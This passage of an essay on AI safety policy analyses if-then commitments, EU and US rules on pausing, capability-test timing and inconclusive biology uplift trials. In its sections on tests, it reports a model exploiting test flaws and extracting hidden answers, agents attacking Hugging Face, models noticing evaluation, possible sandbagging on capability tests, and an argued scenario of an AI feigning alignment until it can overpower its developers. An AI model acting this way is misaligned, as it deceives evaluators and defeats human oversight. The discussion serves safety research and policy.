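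If the developer carried on for a month and only then deleted the promise, it would have broken its own framework during that month, and the attorney general could sue. A single penalty of $1 million is less than the company earns in an hour, though the attorney general might count several violations, and the publicity might cost the company more than the fine. A developer with competent lawyers would avoid this liability by changing the text first.

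When a developer changes its framework, the European Code requires it to record how and why, with a version number and a date, and to give the AI Office the full new text within five business days of confirming it. The developer must also assess whether the framework remains adequate for the risks of its models. Deleting a commitment to stop from the framework doesn't remove the duty to stop, because Measure 4.2 imposes that duty on every signatory whatever its framework contains.

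To continue, the developer would also have to change its criteria, perhaps by raising the threshold for the biological weapons tier. It would then have to justify to the AI Office why a risk that was unacceptable last month is now acceptable, with a safety margin, even though the model has only become more capable. It might have a good justification, such as new experiments showing that the old tests exaggerated what a novice could do. But a regulator with both versions and the test results would have good reason to be suspicious.

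The developer could also withdraw from the Code, which is voluntary, or keep the new model off the European market. If it withdrew, it would still have a general duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risk, and the AI Office would probably examine it more closely. If it stayed out of Europe, it would lose a large market. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that loss is a much stronger deterrent than a $1 million fine. A fine of 3 percent of its turnover would be $300 million.

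Habryka made a similar objection to voluntary policies in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He imagined a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and sends the messages to strangers. The users would rightly feel cheated, even though the site never broke the policy in force at the time. A rule requiring companies to follow their own policies would penalize the site only if it shared the messages before changing the policy.

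It may also discourage developers from making promises at all. When policies were voluntary, a developer that broke a strict promise risked embarrassment. Under SB 53 it also risks a penalty, while a developer with a vague framework risks neither. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identified a related problem in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thought that if legislators mostly require what companies already do, companies have a reason to keep their commitments, because dropping one leaves legislators less to copy.

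Legislators could close most of this gap without choosing any thresholds. They could require a developer to give several months' notice before a weaker framework takes effect, or let a regulator reject the change. Either rule would still let developers correct mistakes, as Karnofsky wanted, but would prevent them from calling a threshold a mistake and weakening it on the day a model reaches it.

### Did any law require a pause by February 2026?

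In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt, and people debating the decision disagreed about what the law already required. Karnofsky wrote that regulation had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious mitigations or a pause under certain circumstances. A commenter replied that Measure 4.2 of the European Code required exactly that, and that the Code's method for judging whether a risk was acceptable was in effect that of a responsible scaling policy. He added that every major developer had said it would comply with the Code, and that SB 53 and the RAISE Act also required developers to have frameworks and follow them. He asked how these rules differed from the kind of regulation that would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitments.

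The commenter had the better reading of the European text on pauses. Measure 4.2 forbids signatories to proceed with development or sale in stated circumstances, and it has no exception for a developer whose rivals carry on. Anthropic had signed the Code, so rewriting its own policy did not free it from this duty. If it determined that a model's systemic risk was unacceptable, it would have to withhold the model from European customers even if its own policy allowed it to go ahead.

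But the commenter overstated how firmly the law bound developers. Meta had refused to sign the EU Code of Practice, the Commission's enforcement powers were still more than five months away, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force. A company could also satisfy Measure 4.2 by judging the risk acceptable, largely by its own criteria. SB 53 required Anthropic to follow its framework, but Anthropic could change the framework. Only a public threshold or a limit on rewriting frameworks would have kept the old promise in place.

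Karnofsky was more accurate about mitigations. Apart from the European list of security measures, the laws describe kinds of protection for developers to consider and let them choose among them. None of the laws requires security against state-backed attackers or safeguards that stop a determined jailbreaker. Karnofsky was also right about "pausing under certain circumstances" if the phrase means circumstances that legislators specify. He was wrong only about a weaker kind of conditional pause, in which the law requires developers to stop under conditions they set themselves.

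Hubinger at Anthropic was more pessimistic. After Habryka quoted an old exchange in which Hubinger had defended the clarity of Anthropic's pause conditions, Hubinger replied that the case for these policies had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation. He wrote that this was now extremely unlikely and that people should therefore have less confidence in that case. He thought Anthropic's new policy relied on transparency instead. Some copies of the discussion omit the commenter's name, but the commenter calls the quoted words his own, and Mowshowitz also attributes the change of mind to Hubinger.

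Taken literally, Hubinger's "extremely unlikely" was too pessimistic even then. Two American states had made company frameworks legally binding, and the European Code had adopted almost all of the frameworks' structure. He more likely meant that the conditions for a pause, which he had hoped to see in law, would not be enacted. The American record supports that prediction, since California's governor vetoed a bill that could have stopped a release and New York removed a similar ban from its own law. The forecast looks less safe after the November 2026 proposals from Amodei and OpenAI's leaders, though neither had become law.

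The law Karnofsky recommends falls between a stop rule and a public threshold. If political will surged, he would want something like the American system for approving medicines, in which a developer must make the case that the risk is low but can choose how to keep it low. Such a system would take the judgment about acceptable risk away from the developer, whereas the European Code leaves it with the developer. He did not want legislators to write detailed lists of protections for the most advanced models, because he thought nobody yet knew enough to write them.

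He made a partial exception for Anthropic's level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, which he thought people understood at least moderately well. Legislators who want to try a public threshold could therefore start there, and wait to set thresholds for AI research until someone can say what would be enough.

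## The assumption that warning comes in time

An if-then commitment depends on warning coming in time, whether a company makes the commitment or a legislature imposes it. The developer has to detect that a model has crossed the threshold, and then finish the mitigations or stop work, before the model does irreversible harm. Even an accurate test for a dangerous capability comes too late if thieves copied the model's weights a month earlier.

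The bet succeeds only if all of the following hold:

1. The danger grows gradually enough for periodic tests to catch it on the way up.
2. The tests draw out most of what the model can do.
3. Somebody foresaw the threat and designed a test for it.
4. The model does no irreversible harm before the test, while the developer is still training it or only the company's own staff are using it.
5. The developer can respond faster than models improve.

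The defenders knew that these were assumptions. Karnofsky conceded in his Carnegie Endowment paper that testers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a threshold capability. He also did not assume that if-then commitments would be developed well enough to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if these arrived within a few years. The defenders' main protection against late warning was the buffer, which makes the test trigger a response early.

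### How early the trigger has to be

Anthropic's first policy called for testing its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. As a buffer, the company aimed to set the trigger at one-sixth of the level it considered dangerous. In the worst case, a model would narrowly miss the trigger and the company would scale up fourfold before testing again. The new model would be past the trigger but still below the dangerous level, and the remaining factor of 1.5 would let training continue while staff ran the tests. OpenAI's policy of the same year called for tests at every increase of more than twofold, and after any major algorithmic breakthrough.

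Anthropic's buffer left no time for building the mitigations, because the company had promised to stop until they were ready. A developer that keeps improving its models in the meantime needs a much larger one. Suppose that measured capability doubles every d months, tests come every I months, the mitigation takes M months, and tests understate what the model can really do by a factor g. Take again a model that narrowly misses the trigger. Capability grows by a factor of 2^(I/d) before the next test and by another 2^(M/d) before the mitigation is ready, and the true level is g times the measured one throughout. The trigger must therefore lie below the dangerous level by a factor of

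g × 2^((M + I)/d).

Suppose the mitigation takes nine months, the tests come every three months, and the tests understate ability by half, so that M = 9, I = 3 and g = 2. These numbers are invented, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimates d for one kind of capability. The researchers timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. They defined a model's time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days, or roughly seven months.

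By 2026 the doubling time was shorter. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the chart that METR replaced in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's new figure is about 3.6 months.

To turn the buffer into a trigger, suppose that a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches one month of work (167 working hours), a level that is also invented.

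| Doubling time | Buffer if development continues | Trigger | Buffer if development stops at the trigger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.6 | 25 hours | 2.7 | 62 hours |
| 4 months | 16 | 10 hours | 3.4 | 50 hours |
| 3.6 months | 20 | 8 hours | 3.6 | 47 hours |

When the doubling time falls from seven months to four, a developer that carries on past the trigger needs more than twice the buffer, even if its tests and engineers are as good as before. With a four-month doubling time, increasing testing to once a month would cut the buffer only from 16 to about 11, whereas stopping at the trigger would cut it to 3.4. A developer that is willing to stop can therefore let its models advance much further before it has to act.

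However, one company's decision to stop does not stop its rivals, so the smaller buffer suits a rule that covers the whole industry. A company that expects to invoke an escape clause should use the larger buffer, because it plans to continue development.

The formula also assumes that d stays the same, but d might fall if the threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If the doubling time fell from four months to two as soon as a model reached the trigger, the buffer would rise from 16 to about 76, which would put the trigger at a little over two hours of work.

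### What an early trigger leaves to agree on

In the earlier model of the bargain, society paid for the mitigation only if the dangerous capability arrived. With a buffer it pays as soon as a model reaches the trigger, which is more likely. Call that chance q. The sceptic in the earlier example put the chance of the capability at 2 percent, the loss at 100, the cost of mitigation at 20 and the cost of testing at 0.5. The commitment is now worth

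0.02 × 100 − 20q − 0.5,

which is positive only if q is below 7.5 percent. A sceptic may well doubt that AI will ever do a month of dangerous work and still think it quite likely to manage a sixteenth of that. If q is 50 percent, the commitment is worth −8.5 to this person, who should refuse it. The worrier, who put the chance of the capability at 50 percent, would gain 29.5 even if a model were certain to reach the trigger.

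The compromise therefore gets harder to reach as AI improves faster. A sceptic could accept a trigger set far above current capabilities because it would probably never be reached, but fast progress calls for one set closer to what AI can already do.

It may even call for a trigger that models have already passed. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, and Faisal's article reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about a working week by November. If a month of work were the dangerous level, a developer that planned to continue while building its mitigations would have needed a trigger of 8 or 10 hours, so a commitment adopted in late 2026 would have taken effect at once. A developer willing to stop would have had a little room left, since a working week is just under 47 hours. At that point, a conditional pause would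 start only a few weeks later than an unconditional one.

### Task length as a stand-in for danger

These figures are not an estimate of when AI becomes dangerous. Nobody has shown that AI's advice on biological weapons improves at the same rate as its software engineering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted and where a computer can check the answers. The acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

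Even within software, a time horizon depends on which tasks are used and whose completion times determine their length. Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's own programming problems and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve them as the staff who maintained the code, so the same problem could count as an hour's work or a day's. Models also did worse on messier tasks of equal length, though they improved on these at a similar rate.

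OpenAI's internal data suggest that METR's horizons overstate what models can do in ordinary work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That implies a horizon of about three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about both current ability and future growth. If the dangerous tasks resemble OpenAI's real work more than METR's test problems, g is below 1 and developers could set their triggers later.

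A developer can't rely on an average score across tasks for timely warning of every threat, because the average would give late warning of a danger that depended on the skills models are best at. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for running models.

Danger can also rise abruptly while a model's skill rises steadily. If a weapons project has ten stages that must all succeed, and the model's help gives a novice a 70 percent chance at each, the whole project succeeds about 3 percent of the time. At 90 percent per stage, it succeeds about 35 percent of the time. A developer that tested only the whole project would see almost no successes until late, so it makes sense to test each stage separately and watch the one with the lowest success rate.

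### Tests that models outgrow

The easy tests in early company policies stop being informative once models pass them, as Karnofsky warned, and developers then need harder ones.

METR ran into this problem repeatedly in 2026. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". Measurements near the ceiling were very imprecise. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) puts the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 at 5 to 66 hours and explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving METR with too few failures to find its limit. That 13-fold range is almost as wide as the 16-fold buffer in the example. A developer with a trigger at 10 hours could not have told whether the model had reached it.

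A few months later, cheating made measurement difficult. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had tried with the same tools. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. METR could publish the findings only after OpenAI's communications and legal teams had approved them.

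In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment. One of these asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. This shows that testers can write tasks that are too hard for current models. But METR had called the previous set nearly saturated nine months earlier, and with a doubling time of four months, capability grows almost fivefold in that time.

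METR's time horizons are not the official test for any weapons threshold, so their failure would not by itself stop a company's biology team from detecting dangerous abilities. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that developers can only measure whether a model has reached a threshold if they draw out its abilities properly. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did worse than an older model on some experimental biology tests, which the company took as a sign that it might not have fully drawn out the new model's abilities. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

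*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) criticises many companies for not saying which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Without a named test, nobody outside the companies can estimate g or judge whether the buffer is large enough.

### Months of use inside the company

Tests timed to a model's release come too late to prevent harm that happens earlier. A model's weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends. An agent can also attack outside systems while its developer is still testing it, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. And a company can use a new model for AI research long before releasing it.

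Google DeepMind's framework promises "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds, set to leave a buffer so that a model should not reach a critical capability before the next assessment. But it doesn't specify the size of that buffer or a fixed interval between tests. The company commits to testing at least before a model's first external deployment and when a model has meaningful new capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it 10 percent for evaluation frequency, and objected that by the time staff notice a jump in capability, it may be too large for the mitigations to handle. It called for tests at regular intervals, whether or not anyone had noticed a change. Outside testers can't make up for the lack of regular tests, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models and warns that METR may measure them late or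 skip them.

Anthropic provided an unusually good test of these problems in 2026. One of its thresholds is AI that speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it reported that it did not believe its models had reached that threshold, and it let METR spend 11 weeks inside the company checking the claim. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Much of the evidence came from three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so the public would have seen a slower trend.

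According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. This is uncertain because METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, which might put AI's contribution just below the threshold, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version. The speed-up also applies only to abilities that are easy to measure.

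If Cotra is right, a company with better access than anyone else said in August that the threshold had not yet been reached, but it had been crossed by the time outsiders finished checking. The checking took a significant part of the time available, since capability that doubles every four months grows by more than half in 11 weeks. The warning still came before any known irreversible harm, so the bet has not failed. But there was little or no buffer left, and crossing this threshold makes every later warning shorter.

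Not all the forecasts were bad. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A company that acted on forecasts like this one, instead of waiting for confirmation that a threshold had been crossed, would have had somewhat more time.

### What Christiano thought early warning was worth

In his 2023 post on responsible scaling, Christiano put the chance that Anthropic's level 3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". He also thought that very good policies, well implemented, might cut the total risk tenfold, mainly because clear signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe.

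His confidence in the level 3 threshold has held up so far. Anthropic activated the level 3 protections in May 2025, and no such catastrophe had happened by then. But one success is weak evidence of whether the right figure was 90 percent or 60, and Anthropic had deliberately set that threshold low. The estimate does not carry over to thresholds for AI research, where the company has less experience and the capability itself shortens the time to respond.

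One reader who had helped draft Anthropic's testing methods agreed with the figure but said it depended on the details. Testers were to count a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10 percent of the time, spend around $1,000 on computing for each task, and train the model on similar tasks first. These rules make g smaller. The reader still saw perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance that better tools and a little extra training could overcome the key limits of the AI agents that already existed.

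Another reader objected more strongly to the tenfold figure, calling it wild. He argued that even if the tests worked almost perfectly, they would probably lead to a pause of a few years at most, and that making advanced AI safe might be far too hard to do in that time. He later accepted that strong regulation could have larger effects than he had assumed, but he still estimated a reduction of only about 1.25-fold.

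Christiano replied that he was imagining international regulation, and that very good policies would require a much longer pause if the problem turned out to be extremely hard. He added that if people had halted a $10 trillion industry over safety, they would also put perhaps a thousand times more effort into solving the problem. His tenfold figure assumed a very good implementation and reflected the chance of getting evidence before a catastrophe. He thought almost all of the risk came from failing to manage dangers people had already seen. Quoting the figure without the assumption of very good implementation makes the policies companies adopted look far more protective than Christiano claimed.

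Some readers worried about threats that nobody had listed. One compared the plan to training on the test set, the mistake of testing a system on the same examples used to build it. Developers who solve every problem they know about and then declare themselves safe have learned nothing about the problems they missed. Christiano agreed that unknown threats were a valid concern, and would have preferred stricter rules for any system larger than Meta's LLaMA. But he thought that governments and companies would not act until somebody persuaded them, and that critics could not shift the burden of proof just by declaring that it had shifted.

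Karnofsky answered that many threats require the same protections, so strong security for model weights would help against dangers nobody had thought of. This is true once the security exists, but under an if-then commitment the developer builds it when a model reaches a threshold on the list, so it protects people from an unlisted danger only if a listed one comes first.

Other dangers may never reach a point where a test could trigger a commitment. A reader asked whether these policies would help if rapid technological change gradually drove society mad or left it in a permanent dystopia. Christiano, who had elsewhere given those outcomes a combined probability of 15 percent, said the policies would not help, and that few AI policies would.

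### Whether the decisive danger gives a usable warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject the assumption that warning will come in time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can only practise on AI too weak to kill everyone, but their methods have to work the first time on AI that could. A system with goals its developers did not share would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to overpower them, so tests would find nothing alarming until it was too late. Lessons from weaker systems may not carry over either, because a stronger system has options that the weaker ones lacked.

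Yudkowsky made a related argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He thought no event short of the disaster would make everyone agree it was time to act, and that even the people closest to a breakthrough often misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

Suppose, in the earlier model, that the commitment averts the loss, and incurs the cost of mitigation, only if warning comes in time, and let w be the chance that it does. For the worrier, the commitment is then worth 40w − 0.5 and a pause is still worth 20, so the commitment is better if w is above about 51 percent. With Christiano's 90 percent, the commitment is worth 35.5. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares would put w close to zero and should want the pause at almost any cost below the loss itself.

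The best reply is that capability thresholds do not depend on detecting an AI system's intentions. A system would presumably be able to do many easier things before it could overpower humanity. Christiano favoured testing whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help, because he thought this was easier than almost anything catastrophic, such as organising a revolution or designing superhuman weapons. A model might fail such tests on purpose, but it would have to start doing so before it reached the threshold, while it was still fairly weak. Its scores would then fall below the trend of earlier models and below its own results on harmless tasks.

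That reply is strong against the claim that there will be no warning signs, since METR's measurements and its investigation of Anthropic found plenty. It is weaker against the worry that the signs will come too late. Christiano himself thought that by the time a model could first survive on its own, there would already be a meaningful chance of catastrophe unless developers had much more thorough tests in place. If AI is speeding up AI research by then, models could go from the easier abilities to the decisive one in a few months.

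Developers can reduce their dependence on warning by reversing the burden of proof at a chosen threshold. Anthropic's early sketch of its level 4 requirements did this by demanding an affirmative case that the model was safe. Christiano expected that making such a case would require new science. Past the threshold, the developer must stop unless it can show that the model is safe, even if tests have found no danger. Yudkowsky and Soares do not believe anyone could show this with current methods, so in their view the rule would amount to an indefinite pause that starts at the threshold. They would still reject any threshold above the capabilities of today's models, because they think nobody knows how much further AI can safely advance.

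## When tests can show neither safety nor danger

More frequent tests and a larger buffer help when warnings would otherwise come too late, but not when a harmless model could have produced the same test result as a dangerous one. Karnofsky calls this the grey zone. A developer in it can no longer make a good case that the risk from its model is low, but cannot make a convincing case that the risk is high either. Anthropic, which calls it a "zone of ambiguity", reported in 2026 that some of its models had clearly come close to its thresholds, but that it could not tell whether they had passed them.

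### Why passing an easy test proves little

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a 2024 essay by the researcher Luca Righetti, describes how models outgrow the easy tests that developers use in place of the real task. Failing such a test is reassuring, but passing it does not show whether a model is dangerous. Models first scored in the top 1 percent on the Biology Olympiad, a competition for school students. Sceptics replied that such tests only covered facts that anyone could look up. The UK AI Safety Institute then had experts write questions that a web search would not answer, and models did as well as PhD students. But making a weapon also takes practical work, and models were still bad at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. Righetti expected them to match experts on that too, perhaps by 2025 or 2026, and thought there would still be credible objections when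 they did.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that any model with the dangerous capability would pass the test, and that a model without it would pass with probability s. Someone who put the chance of the capability at p before the test should put it at zero if the model fails. If the model passes, they should put it at

p / (p + (1 − p)s).

The sceptic and the worrier from the earlier example started at 2 and 50 percent. The values of s below are invented.

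| Test result | Sceptic's new estimate | Worrier's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails | 0 | 0 |
| It passes a test that 10 percent of harmless models would pass | 17 percent | 91 percent |
| It passes a test that 90 percent of harmless models would pass | 2.2 percent | 53 percent |

While models fail an easy test, the sceptic and the worrier agree that there is no danger yet, provided the testers drew out everything the model could do. As models get better at biology in general, the probability s that a harmless model passes rises towards 1. A pass then barely changes either person's view, so they no longer agree.

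Many biology tests have reached that stage. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it, and the latest models score between 55 and 61 percent. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which major AI companies use, found that leading models also match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with software. Companies can no longer use most of these tests to argue that a model is safe because it knows less than a specialist.

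### Safeguards applied on suspicion

Anthropic reached the grey zone in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, and its evidence was mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies of uplift, which is how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. In one Anthropic trial on acquiring biological weapons, which involved no laboratory work, access to Opus 4 improved people's results 2.53-fold. A laboratory study the company ran with eight people found no evidence of uplift.

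Anthropic applied its level 3 protections without claiming to have shown the model was dangerous. The Hindustan Times article reports that OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions in 2025, because none of the three companies could rule out that its models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company had made a considerable effort to find out, including supporting a large laboratory trial.

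### The laboratory trial

The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial between June and August 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience and were randomly divided into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each one came from.

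The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant.

Other results were more favourable to AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without. On the cell-culture task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a modest hindrance to a large benefit,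 but the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85 percent.

The estimate is so imprecise because very few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need about 700 participants for a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

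The result does not show whether the models had crossed Karnofsky's illustrative threshold of a 10 percent chance of success. For the three core tasks, the success rate without AI was 6.6 percent, and the 95 percent interval for the effect of AI runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times that rate, or about 2 to 17 percent. The tasks were also easier than making a weapon, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and participants did not have to combine the steps into one project. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since many participants were not skilled at getting useful answers from the models.

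Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had proposed a more realistic version in his 2024 essay. Each participant would get $50,000 and have to find the right procedure, buy the equipment and do the work. He wondered in a footnote whether a 5 percent success rate would be frightening enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50 percent. In the later trial, which set easier tasks, about 5 percent of participants succeeded with AI and slightly more without it, but nobody had settled in advance what rate would justify drastic action.

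By the time the paper came out in February 2026, most of the models in it were at least eight months old. In his reflections on the trial, published by METR (2026), Righetti notes that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year to check how useful the quicker tests are. That would help, but each result would still describe models that their developers had started to replace.

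### What later studies added

As of November 2026, researchers do not seem to have published a laboratory trial of that year's models. The newest trial with human participants is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection. It gave novices five hours to plan how to reconstruct a virus, and compared those who used an early version of Beam with those who used Kimi K3, an existing model. The novices did no laboratory work, and Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage. Such a comparison can show that releasing one more model adds little danger, but not that either model is safe.

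Studies of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects than the laboratory trial did. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests, and everyone knew whether they had AI, which weakens the study, but an effect this large is hard to attribute to chance. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) concludes that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

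One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn only by practice. Another is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found evidence for this in the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. In one task, participants had to make some choices on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 entered the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41 percent, compared with 21 percent if all 56 are counted. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes behind the failed plans.

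This makes it more likely that a new trial would find a larger effect. It doesn't show how much larger, because some of the people with bad plans might have failed at the practical work anyway. The reanalysis also came out more than fourteen months after the trial ended, so in November 2026 people were still learning whether the models of mid-2025 were dangerous.

### Agreeing on the rule but not on the facts

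People who study this evidence reach opposite conclusions. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, cites the laboratory trial as a sign that novices remain far from building a weapon, because a project fails if any step fails. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills and that inexperience is therefore a weak safeguard.

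People on both sides of this dispute could accept Karnofsky's statement that a model able to act as a weapons adviser needs strong protections, and still disagree about whether a particular model has that ability. The if-then commitment let them postpone their disagreement about what future models will be able to do, but when tests are inconclusive, they have the same disagreement about a current model.

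Some evidence suggests that good studies narrow disagreement about risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Because they saw both at once, the trial's result may not explain all of the convergence. The forecasters also had no stake in the answer, unlike a company that would have to pay for the protections.

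A commitment therefore needs a rule for what happens while the facts are in dispute. A precautionary rule requires the mitigation unless the developer can rule the capability out, while a proof rule requires it only once somebody has shown that the capability is present. The two rules have the same result when the tests are decisive, so people who expect decisive tests may sign a commitment without noticing that they haven't chosen between them.

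When tests can show neither safety nor danger, a precautionary rule and a proof rule give opposite answers, and test results no longer change either answer. If every new model passes the available tests and nobody has a harder one, a precautionary rule applies the mitigation to all of them, while a proof rule applies it to none. When the required response is to stop development, a precautionary rule becomes much the same as the pause that sceptics refused, while a proof rule lets development continue however worried anyone is. The European Code's stop rule is precautionary in form, but it leaves the judgment to the company.

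The choice between the rules matters less when the mitigation costs little. In the earlier model, the mitigation averts a loss of 100, so it is worth applying if it costs less than 100 times the chance that the capability is present. After an AI model passes the easier test in the table above, the sceptic puts that chance at 2.2 percent and the worrier puts it at 53 percent.

| Cost of the mitigation | Worth applying if the chance is above | Sceptic | Worrier |
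|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | Apply it | Apply it |
| 20 | 20 percent | Wait for proof | Apply it |
| 80 | 80 percent | Wait for proof | Wait for proof |

If the mitigation costs 1, both people agree to apply it, even though they disagree just as much about the facts. At a cost of 20, they need a rule on the burden of proof, and each will want a different one. At 80, even the worrier would wait, but only because the loss in the model is 100. Someone who fears human extinction would put the loss far higher and apply the mitigation at any of these costs.

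### Losing the case for safety before winning the case for danger

Defenders of if-then commitments had hoped that evidence from thresholds would persuade other companies and governments. METR's 2023 escape clause even depended on a developer being able to announce that its own models posed an immediate danger of catastrophe and then press for action.

Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that this was a mistake. He no longer believed in a single "risk line" that would come early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk on the world, but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. A company first loses the ability to show that its model is safe, and it can convince others that the model is dangerous only later, perhaps much later. Karnofsky expected a long period between these two points. He thought a company that stopped alone during that period would probably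 look as if it were "crying wolf".

Anthropic gave the same explanation for its failure to create a consensus, saying that its own uncertainty made its case weak when it asked other companies and governments to act. Asking them to act because it could not rule out a danger meant asking them to accept a precautionary rule, and many of them had never agreed to one.

Inconclusive test results made a weak case partly because of their audience. A regulator of nuclear reactors or medicines would normally withhold approval from anything that couldn't be shown to be safe. Karnofsky acknowledged that he may have overestimated policymakers' appetite for treating AI as dangerous until proven safe. The same results would have made a strong case to a government that already took that view. Better science is therefore one way out of the grey zone, but legislators could also provide one by deciding who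 bears the burden of proof.

### Where precaution was affordable

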